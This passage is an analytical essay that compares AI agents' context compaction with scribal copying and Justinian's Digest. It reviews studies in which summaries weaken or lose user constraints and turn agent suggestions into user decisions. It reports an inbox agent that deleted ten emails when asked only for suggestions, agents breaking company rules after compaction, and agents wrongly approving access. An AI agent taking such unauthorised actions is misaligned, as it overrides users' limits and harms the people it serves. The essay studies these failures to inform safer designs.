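Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more. Human experts' summaries of the full articles did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries of the same articles as for the experts'.

Some of the changes counted as generalisations are harmless, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with". Peters and Chin-Yee present Claude as an exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That is less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalised at twice the rate of the abstracts, a difference that only narrowly missed significance.

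These models are now old. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones on a narrower question, which was whether a rewritten sentence expresses the same degree of certainty as its source. One task was to rewrite scientific findings as newspaper text, and another was to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. These are the results for the newest model they tested from each company, in percent of sentences (the "less certain" figures follow by subtraction):

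| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. They usually make it sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 made claims sound less certain in the news task. The judgments of certainty are somewhat unreliable, because the 129 people who compared pairs of sentences agreed only weakly with one another. However, the judge model matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

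Belem and colleagues also ran smaller models on 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to compaction. In that test, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims and rose at least three times as often as it fell. They have not yet fully validated the judge for longer texts.

Specific instructions reduced distortion in their tests. In the news task, the smaller models distorted 64.3% of sentences under the plain prompt, but 41.9% when the prompt also told them to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. Roughly as many of the remaining errors overstated certainty as understated it. An instruction can therefore correct a model's overall bias and still leave many individual sentences wrong.

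Summarising may be especially likely to remove informal hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which examined Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising mainly removed conversational expressions of uncertainty and left formal ones relatively more prominent. People often write to agents conversationally. "Maybe hold off on deleting for now" is a polite order to wait, and a summariser that dropped "maybe" as filler would make it firmer.

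### From "must" to "should"

All of this evidence concerns claims, whereas a constraint is an order. If models treated orders as they usually treat claims, they would turn "should" into "must" and make constraints stricter. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. It found that AI-generated text used "must" more often than human writing (3.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with 2.5) and "should" less often. But it compared separate texts, not an instruction with its summary.

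The choice of verb probably affects how a model interprets the summary. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly classified sentences with words like "must" and "have to" as obligations, even when the content didn't call for it. Using weaker words such as "recommend" or "consider" did not reliably correct this bias, and may have made the original sentences less forceful.

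No known study measures whether "must" becomes "should" in agent memory. ConPACT can't show this because its judge answers only yes or no. The judge is instructed to count a paraphrased or shortened constraint as present unless it is too weak for an assistant to recover as a rule for the session. It could therefore count "avoid deleting" as preserving "never delete". Wang and colleagues improved retention with a prompt that also asked for each constraint's "operative conditions and details", but a yes-or-no score doesn't measure whether those survived.

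The closest thing to a measurement comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who mainly found that safety rules disappear over five successive compactions. Their automatic test checks whether a rule's key words survive. Two people also labeled a sample of 100 results, with "weakened" as one of four labels. They judged that 28% of the results the test had counted as preserved were weakened, mostly because a qualifier was missing. Most of these came from the harshest setting, which cut the text to a tenth of its length.

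Human judgment also lowered the scores of some methods much more than others. The share of rules preserved fell from 71% to 41% for a method that prunes text by word frequency, but only from 91% to 86% for the researchers' own method, which keeps safety rules word for word. The researchers don't give figures like these for summaries written by a model. The label also doesn't record which part of a rule changed or whether the rule's force changed.

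Researchers could test this directly by inserting constraints with all six parts into long histories, then scoring each part separately in the summary and recording the direction of any change. Half the constraints should use "must" and half "should". If "must" often became "should" but the reverse was rare, that would be evidence of weakening. If both drifted towards the same verb, the summariser would be writing in its usual style, much as Lucan's copyists may have made his text more consistent than he wrote it.

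## Added words and lost attributions

Scribes added words as well as losing them, and many of the additions came from the margins. A reader would write a gloss, a short explanation or comment, beside the text or between its lines. Correctors used the same margins to supply lines that an earlier scribe had skipped, so a later scribe could mistake the gloss for a skipped line and copy it into the text where it seemed to fit. The gloss was then in the same handwriting as the text around it, so later readers had no reason to doubt that the author wrote it.

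Editors usually have to infer that a marginal note was copied into the text, but Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, found that it had happened to one of his own. He had explained a Greek verb in the margin beside a verse of Psalm 74. In a letter from around the year 400 (number 106 in modern editions), he complained that some rash person had copied the explanation into the psalm itself.

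Aidan Conti notes in Roelli's handbook that scholars often use "gloss-incorporation" and "interpolation" interchangeably. The distinction is still useful, because gloss incorporation is a mistake about what belongs to the text, whereas an interpolation in the narrow sense is a deliberate change. People can also tamper with an agent's memory deliberately, but the concern here is unintended changes. Deliberate changes to old texts are still relevant because scholars spent decades trying to detect them from the altered text alone.

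### Justinian's Digest

In 530 the emperor Justinian ordered a commission under his minister Tribonian to condense the writings of the Roman jurists, most of them at least three centuries old, into what became the Digest. According to *Tanta*, the decree that confirmed the Digest in 533, the commission reduced almost two thousand books containing more than three million lines to fifty books of about 150,000 lines (English version in Scott, 1932, *Concerning the Confirmation of the Digest*). That is a cut of 95%, close to the 97% in Anthropic's worked example of compaction. Justinian conceded that the commission might have missed something useful, but thought it better to lose "a few good passages" than to bury readers in worthless ones.

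The commission had authority to change the texts as well as select them. *Gradenwitz, Riccobono und die Entwicklung der Interpolationenkritik* (2019), a book review, quotes its instructions to remove what was superfluous and complete what was imperfect. The old texts referred, for example, to *mancipatio*, a ritual for transferring land, slaves and cattle that was obsolete by then. The compilers had to bring such passages into line with the law of their own time.

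Each excerpt kept its jurist's name, out of what Justinian called reverence for antiquity, so Ulpian's name can appear above words that Ulpian never wrote. The excerpts also gained the emperor's authority, whereas a judge might once have weighed one jurist's opinion against another's. Justinian forbade anyone to compare the new version with the old. According to the encyclopedia article *Corpus Juris Civilis*, the classical jurists' own writings were no longer available soon after the Digest came into force.

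### The hunt for interpolations

Renaissance scholars already knew that the compilers had altered their sources. The systematic search for alterations began in Germany in the late nineteenth century, notably with Otto Gradenwitz's 1887 book. Scholars looked for signs of later editing, such as bad grammar, Greek turns of phrase, weak reasoning, or words that a classical jurist supposedly wouldn't have used.

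Scholars took the search for interpolations too far. *Gradenwitz, Riccobono und die Entwicklung der Interpolationenkritik* recounts that they could declare whatever bothered them an interpolation, which made their theories impossible to refute. By 1925 Otto Lenel, who had promoted the method early on, was denouncing the "hunt for interpolations".

Buckland (1924), in *Interpolations in the Digest*, checked how much the compilers had really changed. About 165 passages of the Digest also survive in copies that don't depend on it, and he compared the two versions of each. Legal historians use "interpolation" for anything the compilers added, altered or omitted, so he separated changes of wording from changes to the legal rule:

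| Result of the comparison | Passages |
|---|---|
| Same rule, though usually in different words | about 125 |
| Changes that the compilers' instructions called for, such as cutting references to abolished institutions | about 20 |
| Other differences in the rule | about 20 |

The hunters went wrong because rewording was poor evidence that the law had changed. The compilers did abbreviate and paraphrase, so the signs of rewording were often real. But most of the 125 passages with an unchanged rule had also been reworded. That makes at least 63, compared with about 40 passages where the rule differed, so a scholar who took every sign of rewording as a sign of changed law would have been wrong more than half the time. Buckland warned that 165 passages are very few compared with the whole Digest, but no others could be checked.

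Even the last group contains false alarms. In one passage, a slave has been injured but hasn't lost market value. The Digest lets the owner recover the cost of treatment, but the independent copy has an extra negative and denies the claim. Buckland argued that the Digest was right. He suggested that a scribe of the other version had accidentally dropped a clause, and that someone then added the negative to make sense of the rest, which reversed the rule.

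Scholars also made mistakes about particular passages. Nearly everyone agreed that the inflated language of one text, about renewing a claim over a slave's debts, could not be Ulpian's. Then a fragment turned up from a copy made a century or more before the Digest, with substantially the same wording. This showed that Tribonian had not added the language, but one scholar, Ebrard, moved the supposed interpolation to an earlier date.

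The Italian scholar Emilio Albertario proposed a more precise test, based on the word *hodie*, "nowadays". He claimed that classical jurists who used it to introduce a new rule nearly always named the law that had made the change, while Justinian rarely did so in his own textbook, the *Institutes*. Albertario concluded that the word was genuine in the ten places where the Digest names the law and interpolated in the 26 where it doesn't.

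Buckland counted the examples in the *Institutes* again and found at least twelve, six of which named the law. In most of the others, the change had come about through disuse, there was no known law to name, or the text gave a different reason. Only one clearly fitted the habit Albertario attributed to Justinian. The clue was about as likely under either explanation, so it hardly changed the odds. Where a law existed but was not named, the compilers might have cut only the reference to it.

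Since the 1960s most scholars have come to think that Justinian's compilers altered less than the interpolation hunters believed. They now attribute many of the changes to gradual, almost unconscious alteration before Justinian's time. Some explanations that look like additions may be old glosses, as Buckland recognised. Sorka, in *Interpolacje „Digestów” justyniańskich*, argues that the hunters' conjectures crowded out interpretation and led to a crisis of confidence. Zuccotti (2023), in *Considerazioni minime sulla terminologia tardoantica negli interventi sui testi classici*, thinks the reaction then went too far the other way and made scholars superficial in their study of the sources.

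Anyone who looks for altered constraints in an agent's summaries can make the same mistake. A summariser rewords almost everything, so unfamiliar wording is even weaker evidence of alteration there than in the Digest. Before relying on any test, one should run it on summaries whose sources survive and count how often it flags a faithful one. If false alarms are common, people will probably start ignoring the test, as some Romanists seem to have done with interpolations.

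### From a suggestion to a task

Each passage in an agent's history carries a label that works something like a manuscript's margin, showing whether the passage came from the user, the model or a tool, such as the program that fetches emails. A summariser usually writes one continuous text without these labels, so an order from the user and a remark from an email can end up side by side in the same voice.

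The rewritten task in the inbox experiment may be a case of this. In the session Wang and colleagues print, a request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. The word "spam" also seems to have been added, since the user had listed only newsletters, promotions, automated notifications and anything obviously outdated.

By the time of compaction, the history probably contained many deletion suggestions from the agent itself. If the summariser merged these with the user's request, it made the scribe's mistake of moving a comment into the main text. But it may only have shortened "suggest what you would delete" too far. One printed session can't show which happened. A better test would compare summaries of two histories with the same request, one in which the agent had already suggested deletions and one in which it had only read emails.

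### Authority collapse

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in long-term memory. They studied consolidation, in which a model turns a labelled history into short notes for later tasks. If a user mentions living in Seattle, the note might be "The user lives in Seattle". A third party's report could produce the same note, although only the user's own statement would justify changing the address in the user's profile. The researchers call this failure *authority collapse*, in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits its source placed on how the agent may use it.

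Their definition compares two sets of uses. Let Π(ℓ) be the uses that the source permits, where ℓ is the authority of that source, and let Π̂(m) be the uses that the stored note m implies. An upgrade has occurred when

Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ)

or in other words, when the note implies at least one use that the source didn't permit. This doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A calendar tool can be right that Tuesday is free without showing that the user wants a meeting on Tuesday.

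To test this, the researchers wrote 350 pairs of histories based on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and a telecoms company. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. The user stated the claim directly in one history, while in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then wrote notes using seven sets of instructions, five of which the researchers adapted from existing memory systems.

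Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with instructions from the memory system Mem0, avoided it only because it kept none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

The figure of 48 out of 49 doesn't show how often upgrades happened, because a combination counted if it produced even one in 350 cases. The rates in the 48 combinations ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%. On average, the models left 74.0% of the unauthorised claims out of their notes, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and upgraded 17.8%. About two-thirds of the unauthorised claims that got into memory therefore lost their limits. The models kept 61.5% of the claims that users had stated themselves, which suggests that the source of a claim influenced what they stored even when they didn't record that source.

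When the researchers told the models which passage to keep, retention of the unauthorised claims rose to 83.5%, but 55.8% of all cases became upgrades. When they also asked for the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, retention stayed almost the same and upgrades fell to 9.9%. They conclude that the main weakness lies in the models, which seems too strong because changing the prompt removed more than four-fifths of the upgrades.

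A separate test gave each model a ready-made note and a task that depended on it. These are the average rates, in percent, at which the models took the action when the user had not authorised it and when the user had:

| What the model received | Not authorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
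| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with both | 2.7 | 53.9 |

With the claim alone, the models acted equally often in both cases, as expected if nothing in the note distinguished them. The warning made them act less often but no more selectively. The label made them selective, although GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorised action 33.1% of the time when given the label without the source.

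When a model assigned the labels automatically in a complete run from history to action, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of authorised tasks completed hardly changed. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary systems, because the instructions for writing the notes in that run excluded information about sources. The researchers also decided in advance that a tool result could never authorise an action, and some users would want a looser rule.

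The most worrying error for constraints is recording an agent's suggestion as a user's decision. Suppose the user has written "delete nothing until I confirm" and the agent has suggested deleting forty newsletters. A summary could preserve the constraint word for word and add that the user has decided to delete the newsletters. The summary would pass a test of retention, but the agent would appear to have the confirmation it needed.

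### Hearsay and outdated facts

A lost attribution can also make a claim look more certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote the remarks as confident facts in all ten tests, while a store that kept each message verbatim never did.

In another of Kwon's tests, the information was true at first. Alice was an administrator when the conversation mentioned it, but she lost the role in a later session that the memory never received. Both products kept her promotion stated as a fact, with nothing to mark it as out of date. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly approved 11 of 16 access requests with Mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. When the correction came in the same conversation, both products updated the note and the agent made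 no wrong approvals. There were only four conversations of each kind, so the exact rates don't mean much.

Kwon also varied the note's wording directly. "Alice's clearance is admin" led to wrong approvals 81% of the time in all five models tested. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference in four of them. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%, but most models treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion. Like the results from Zhan and colleagues, this suggests that naming the source in words isn't reliable protection.

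The two papers' findings on labels seem to conflict. Kwon found that marking a note "unverified" had no effect on two of the five models in one access test and only a partial effect on the others. One likely reason is that "unverified" only warns the model, while an authority label concerns what the model may do with the claim. Another may be that several of Kwon's models were much older. A direct instruction to distrust the memory prevented the wrong approvals, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. A second source worked better. Given a staff directory to check the note against, the three models Kwon tested refused the requests that Alice's real role didn't allow and approved the legitimate ones, though the directory in that test was always right.

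## Differences between copyists and losses over repeated copying

How often a text loses or changes something depends partly on who copies it. An editor can infer much more from an omission if the scribe rarely skipped words. Summarisers differ too, and a long-running agent may pass the same constraint through a summariser dozens of times, so even a small difference in error rate can have a large effect by the end.

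### How scholars profile a scribe

In 1965 the American scholar Ernest Colwell used singular readings, the wordings found in only one manuscript, to describe how three scribes worked. Royse (2010), in *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri*, studied the same three papyri and added three more. These are their profiles, as Head (2004), in *The Habits of New Testament Copyists*, summarises them:

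| Papyrus | Profile of the scribe |
|---|---|
| P45 | Copied whole phrases, aimed to convey the meaning, and preferred to be brief |
| P66 | Copied syllables, carelessly, and wrote a lot of nonsense, though someone checked the result |
| P75 | Copied letter by letter and meant to be accurate |
| P46 | Confused similar sounds and abbreviations, and regularly left words out |
| P47 | Misspelled words, skipped passages, and tended to improve the grammar and style |
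| P72 | Spelled erratically, dropped single words, and showed an interest in the divinity of Christ |

An editor can use such a profile to weigh a variant. If a sentence is missing only from P47, the scribe may well have skipped it. The scribe of P45 worked more like a summariser than the other five did, so if P45 has a shorter phrasing than every other manuscript, the scribe may have condensed the sentence on purpose.

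Whether omissions or additions are more common depends on which readings one counts. In the Letter of James, omissions outnumber additions among all singular readings. Among the 493 that are plain errors, the blog Evangelical Textual Criticism (2016) counted almost twice as many additions as omissions. Plain errors are better evidence of what a scribe did, because later scribes were less likely to copy nonsense, but only 40% of the singular readings in James are plain errors.

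Averages over many scribes can also mislead. In the second chapter of Mark, two manuscripts account for 27% of the singular readings that Wilson found. Nearly half of their 58 readings reword the text without making it easier or harder. The chapter's average therefore overstates how much most scribes reword and understates how much these two do.

### Errors that the scribe inherited

A singular reading can be older than the manuscript that contains it. If the exemplar is lost and no other copy of it survives, scholars may blame the scribe for the exemplar's mistakes.

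Marchetti (2019), in *"Scribal behaviour" e "scribal habits"*, studied copies of Dante's *Comedy* whose exemplars still exist, using a sample of 1,625 verses. Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Colwell, Direct Copies, and Singular Readings in Dante* (2019) quotes his finding that, in one copy, the copyist's own errors affect 0.06% of the verses and errors from earlier copies affect 17.6%. If these percentages come from the same sample, the copyist made a mistake in one verse and inherited mistakes in 286. Without the exemplar, scholars would have concluded that this very careful copyist had rewritten the poem.

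Royse knew about this problem and used the term "complex scribe" for a series of copyists whose errors scholars can't separate. If two scribes in succession each make one skip per page and only the second copy survives, it will contain two skips per page, and its scribe will look twice as careless as he was. Royse thought such a series was so unlikely for his six papyri that he didn't keep mentioning it. Marchetti replied that nobody can know how many lost copies preceded a manuscript.

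The method's accuracy therefore varies widely. In *Scribal Habits in Selected New Testament Manuscripts, Including those with Surviving Exemplars*, Farnes (2018) applied it to copies that he could compare with their exemplars, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 93%.

If an agent's memory system keeps its snapshots, researchers can avoid this problem by counting only what each summary lost. Studies of agents don't always do this, which affects one of the main results below.

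### How accurate scribes were

Some published error rates, such as one error per page, are only assumptions made for the sake of argument. Better estimates come from copies whose source manuscripts survive, but there are few such copies.

The most accurate scribe in Farnes's study was Camillus Venetus, who copied a Greek manuscript of John's Gospel in the sixteenth century. In a little over 4,000 words, he added one word and left out seven. He made 2.22 changes of all kinds per thousand words. David Parker, who studied a Latin Bible in the same way, found about ten.

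Two medieval copies of Codex Claromontanus, a manuscript of Paul's letters in Greek and Latin, neither add nor lose any Greek words, although they contain misspellings and substitutions. The same scribes copied the Latin less faithfully, losing words and often changing the text to match the Vulgate, the standard Latin Bible. Farnes connects this with their better knowledge of Latin, since a scribe who understands a text is more able to change it.

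Farnes also found that error rates fell over the centuries, perhaps because readers came to know the text so well that they would notice a change. The evidence for this is thin. Matthew Burks, who reviewed Farnes's book, points out that the book doesn't explain how Farnes chose the passages he tested.

Even the higher rate is low for a short constraint. "Delete nothing until I confirm" has five words, so five successive copies give scribes 25 chances to change one. At ten changes per thousand words, and assuming errors fall evenly, the chance that all five words stay unchanged is 0.99²⁵, or 78%. At Venetus's rate it is 95%. Some of the changes would be harmless misspellings.

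### Crossing summarisers with agents

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides something close to a scribal profile for summarisers. Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does ordinary work until someone asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's last command for the forbidden effect, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

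Seven models each went through 27 sessions, three for each of nine rules. None broke a rule when they could see the full history. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of sessions overall, but the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%. Each agent worked from a summary written by its own model, so a low rate could mean either that the model wrote good summaries or that it behaved cautiously without the rule.

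To separate these explanations, Chen had three models write summaries and gave each model's summaries to all three as agents. This part of the study used five company rules, with 15 sessions for each combination. The table gives the percentage of sessions with a violation (the averages follow from Chen's figures):

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
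| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 | 60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Average | 56 | 38 | 29 | 41 |

GLM's good record came mainly from its summaries. GLM broke the rule in 53% of sessions when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, while DeepSeek broke it in only 13% when it worked from a summary by GLM.

Violations depend more on the summariser than on the agent, but Chen goes a little too far in concluding that they don't depend on the agent. The averages vary by 51 points between summarisers and by 27 between agents. With DeepSeek's summaries, the result ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. The agent probably matters most when the summary omits the rule, because it then relies only on its default behaviour.

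A further test with GLM supports the idea that the missing rule causes the violations. GLM never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Across a larger set of sessions, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived in the summary and in 38% of the 315 cases where it dropped out. These figures include runs in which an attacker tried to influence the summary. Chen also had three other models judge 81 compaction sessions by majority vote. In those sessions, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it survived and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

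The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the three judges labelled every rule as dropped, so a rule met the strict standard for surviving only if both of the others said it had. With 18 cases, the true rate could still be above 10%. In two of 25 sessions in the inbox experiment, the agent broke a constraint that was still in the summary. Chen's test may be easier for the agent, because the forbidden request clearly conflicts with the rule.

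The 40% is close to the 47% that Chen measured when agents had never received a rule. Chen suggests that compaction can even be worse than giving no rule, because DeepSeek's rate was 59% after compaction (16 of 27 sessions) and 37% without a rule (10 of 27). That difference could easily be chance, and over all seven models the rate was lower after compaction than without a rule.

### What a good record can hide

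Compaction increased violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only six. The company rules included a $100 limit on purchases and a requirement to write emails in English. The safety norms included not revealing a customer's social security number and not deleting a production database.

Summaries may not have preserved the safety norms any better, because a model will usually refuse to reveal a social security number even if its summary has lost the rule against it. But it wouldn't have learned one company's purchase limit in training. A test that uses only safety norms could therefore make a poor summariser look reliable. Profiling a summariser requires checking the summary itself or using rules that the agent wouldn't follow unprompted.

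A summariser also keeps fewer rules when its word limit is tighter. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

The surrounding software also affects how often violations occur. GLM had no violations after compaction in Chen's main test, but its violation rate was 70% in 20 sessions that used the summarising component of LangMem, a memory product. Farnes describes a copy of Claromontanus whose two scribes had different spelling habits, yet usually followed the same corrector and both ignored corrections in the margin. He suspects that a patron had told them how to treat corrections. GLM's behaviour as a summariser likewise partly reflects the instructions it received.

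### Five rounds of compaction

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how many safety rules remain when a model repeatedly compacts the same text. They took 20 sets of instructions for coding agents from public repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact them five times, at "50% per round". They prompted it to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53% of the rules were left, and after five, 10% were left.

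If each round had kept 53% of the rules that remained, the share left after five would have been

0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

The observed 10% is more than twice that. It implies an average retention of about 63% per round (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). Since the first round kept 53%, the other four must have kept about 66% each on average.

One possible reason is that some rules were more likely to survive copying from the start. For example, half of a set of 100 rules might have a 72% chance of surviving each round, and the other half a 34% chance. I chose these numbers to fit the two measured results, but others would fit too.

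| Round | Hardy rules left | Fragile rules left | Total | Kept in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 36 | 17 | 53 | 53% |
| 2 | 26 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 21 | 65% |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 68% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70% |

In this example, the average improves in later rounds because the fragile rules disappear early and the sturdier ones remain. No individual rule becomes safer, so the improvement shouldn't reassure a user whose constraint is fragile.

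Another possibility is that rules become less likely to be lost once they are in a summary, because they have less text around them. This fits the ConPACT tests, where constraints survived better in shorter histories. Repeating the first compaction several times would help to decide between the two explanations. If the same rules survived every time, some rules are more likely to survive than others, but if the surviving rules varied, the later improvement probably comes from the shorter text.

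It is also hard to separate the loss caused by repetition from the loss caused by shortening. A single cut to half the length kept 53% of the rules, a cut to a quarter kept 39%, and a cut to a tenth kept 24%. Five successive halvings would leave 3% of the text. If the trend of the single cuts continued, one cut to that length would keep roughly 13% of the rules, which is not far from the 10% left after five rounds. Repetition itself may therefore have caused little of the loss.

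However, the text may not have shrunk that far. The researchers' own method, which keeps safety rules word for word, retained 96% of them over five rounds but only 80% after a single cut to a tenth of the original length. This difference would be surprising if the five rounds had left much less text than the single cut.

In the single-cut tests, the researchers also truncated any output over the limit before scoring it, so some of the missing rules may have been in the text they removed. They ran the five-round test on only two of their four model families.

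### Thirty summaries of three rules

Salle and colleagues followed constraints for longer, in the task where agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The rules appear once, in the first message. The table compares the average number missing from each summary with what would remain if every compaction lost the same share as the first (the percentages follow from their counts):

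| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Rules retained | Retained at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 0.002% |

After the first compaction, rules are lost much more slowly than a constant rate would predict. From the first compaction to the tenth, the average loss works out to keeping about 93% of the remaining rules each round. As in the five-round test, the rules or runs that survive the first compaction may be more resistant to loss.

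A second complication is that different models contribute to different parts of this series. At the lowest compaction threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, averaged over the study's three benchmarks. The late summaries therefore come mostly from the two GPT models, which also lost the most rules. Few runs went beyond the 28th compaction.

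This change in the mix could raise the average even if no rule disappeared after the first summary. Suppose that each model's summaries always lacked that model's actual average number of rules, which is 0.51 for Opus, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for Codex. With equal numbers of summaries from each, the average would be 1.67. It would rise to 2.25 once the Opus runs had ended and to 2.73 once only Codex remained.

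Some of the increase must still be real. At the first compaction, both GPT models already lacked more than one rule on average, and the average across all three models was 0.92. If each model contributed the same number of summaries there, Codex lacked at most about 1.8 rules. Its average over all its summaries was 2.73, so it must have lost more later.

The models' averages have the same weakness as a profile based on singular readings. Salle and colleagues describe them as rules dropped per compaction, but the averages include every rule missing from a summary, even those an earlier summary had already lost. If a run loses all three rules at the first compaction and then compacts 27 more times, the count reaches 84, although the summariser lost only three. This probably inflates Codex's average the most, because Codex compacted most often.

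A fairer profile would count only the rules present in one summary and missing from the next. The researchers' data should allow this, because their judge model recorded which rules each summary contained. Its labels seem reliable enough. In a check of 110 summaries, a person and the judge disagreed on 21 labels, and in 16 of those the judge marked a rule present that the person considered missing. The true losses may therefore be slightly larger than reported.

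### Telephone games and repeated edits

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts down a chain in the same way and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. They found that some properties drifted towards an *attractor*, a value that a chain tends to approach from different starting points. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and the results varied with the model and its instructions.

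If the strictness of a constraint also has an attractor, repeated rewording would move the constraint towards some standard form, perhaps "ask before taking destructive actions", and keep it there rather than weaken it indefinitely. Loose constraints would become stricter and strict ones looser. Researchers could test this by starting some chains with a very strict rule and others with a very loose one, then checking whether the final rules are similarly strict.

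*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used chains of translations, some of which passed through several languages and models. Distortion built up along the chain. A lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. The same was true of prompts that restricted how far the model could depart from the text. A translator is supposed to keep everything, so these chains resemble scribal copying more than compaction.

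Repeated editing is even closer to a scribe's work, because the model should leave most of the document unchanged. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

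A 25% loss over 20 interactions averages about 1.4% per interaction (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75), but the errors were few and severe, so a document might stay intact through several edits and then lose a large part in one. A file of standing instructions is at the same risk if an agent keeps editing it, and a check after the first few edits might find nothing wrong. Newer models may do better.

In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang studied notes that a model rewrites as it gains experience. Without notes, GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles every time. It then received the correct solutions and repeatedly rewrote its notes to include what it had learned. With those notes, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 54% (Zhang's summary instead gives 54% as the failure rate).

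One set of notes, by the smaller GPT-5-mini, lost a detail needed for its task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size" as a possible measure, but the fiftieth referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". The later phrase sounds more precise, but a reader can't tell from it what to measure. A constraint rewritten in the same way might become "respect the user's conditions for sensitive actions", without the conditions.

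According to Zhang, the model treats the previous version of the notes as fact each time it rewrites them, and specific details are the most likely to drop out because they are the hardest for the model to predict. The notes then drift towards the model's prediction of what a good lesson looks like, which acts much like an attractor.

Zhang cites a comparison over 15 science tasks where notes based only on the current task led to scores 203 points higher than notes that also covered all the earlier tasks. This is weaker support than it seems, because notes about only the current task are also more relevant to it. A better comparison would use notes that cover the same tasks and vary only the number of rewrites.

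Repeated copying didn't always shorten manuscripts. Farnes found no scribe who added more words than he lost, yet the Greek New Testament grew longer over the centuries, and he asks how. One reason may be that scribes and readers compared manuscripts and restored or added words they found in other copies. An agent with a single chain of summaries has no other copy to compare unless the system has kept one.

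## Building a family tree from shared errors

When several copies of a text survive, their errors can show how they are related. Two manuscripts with the same unusual error probably inherited it from a common ancestor, and an editor who traces enough of these shared errors can draw the stemma. An agent system can produce a similar set of copies when a user continues one conversation in two separate sessions, or when several agents each work from their own summary of it. If one agent then breaks a rule, the errors in the summaries may help show where its version of the rule came from.

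Scholars usually call the procedure Lachmann's method, after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851). But Paolo Chiesa points out in Roelli's handbook that many people developed it, from the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth. Its central rule, that only shared errors prove kinship, came into systematic use after Lachmann's death. Paolo Trovato, who also contributed to the handbook, dates this to 1872, when Gaston Paris published his edition of the *Life of Saint Alexis*. The German classicist Paul Maas condensed the method into a short treatise in 1927 and set out its types of error in a paper ten years later.

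### From manuscripts to a tree

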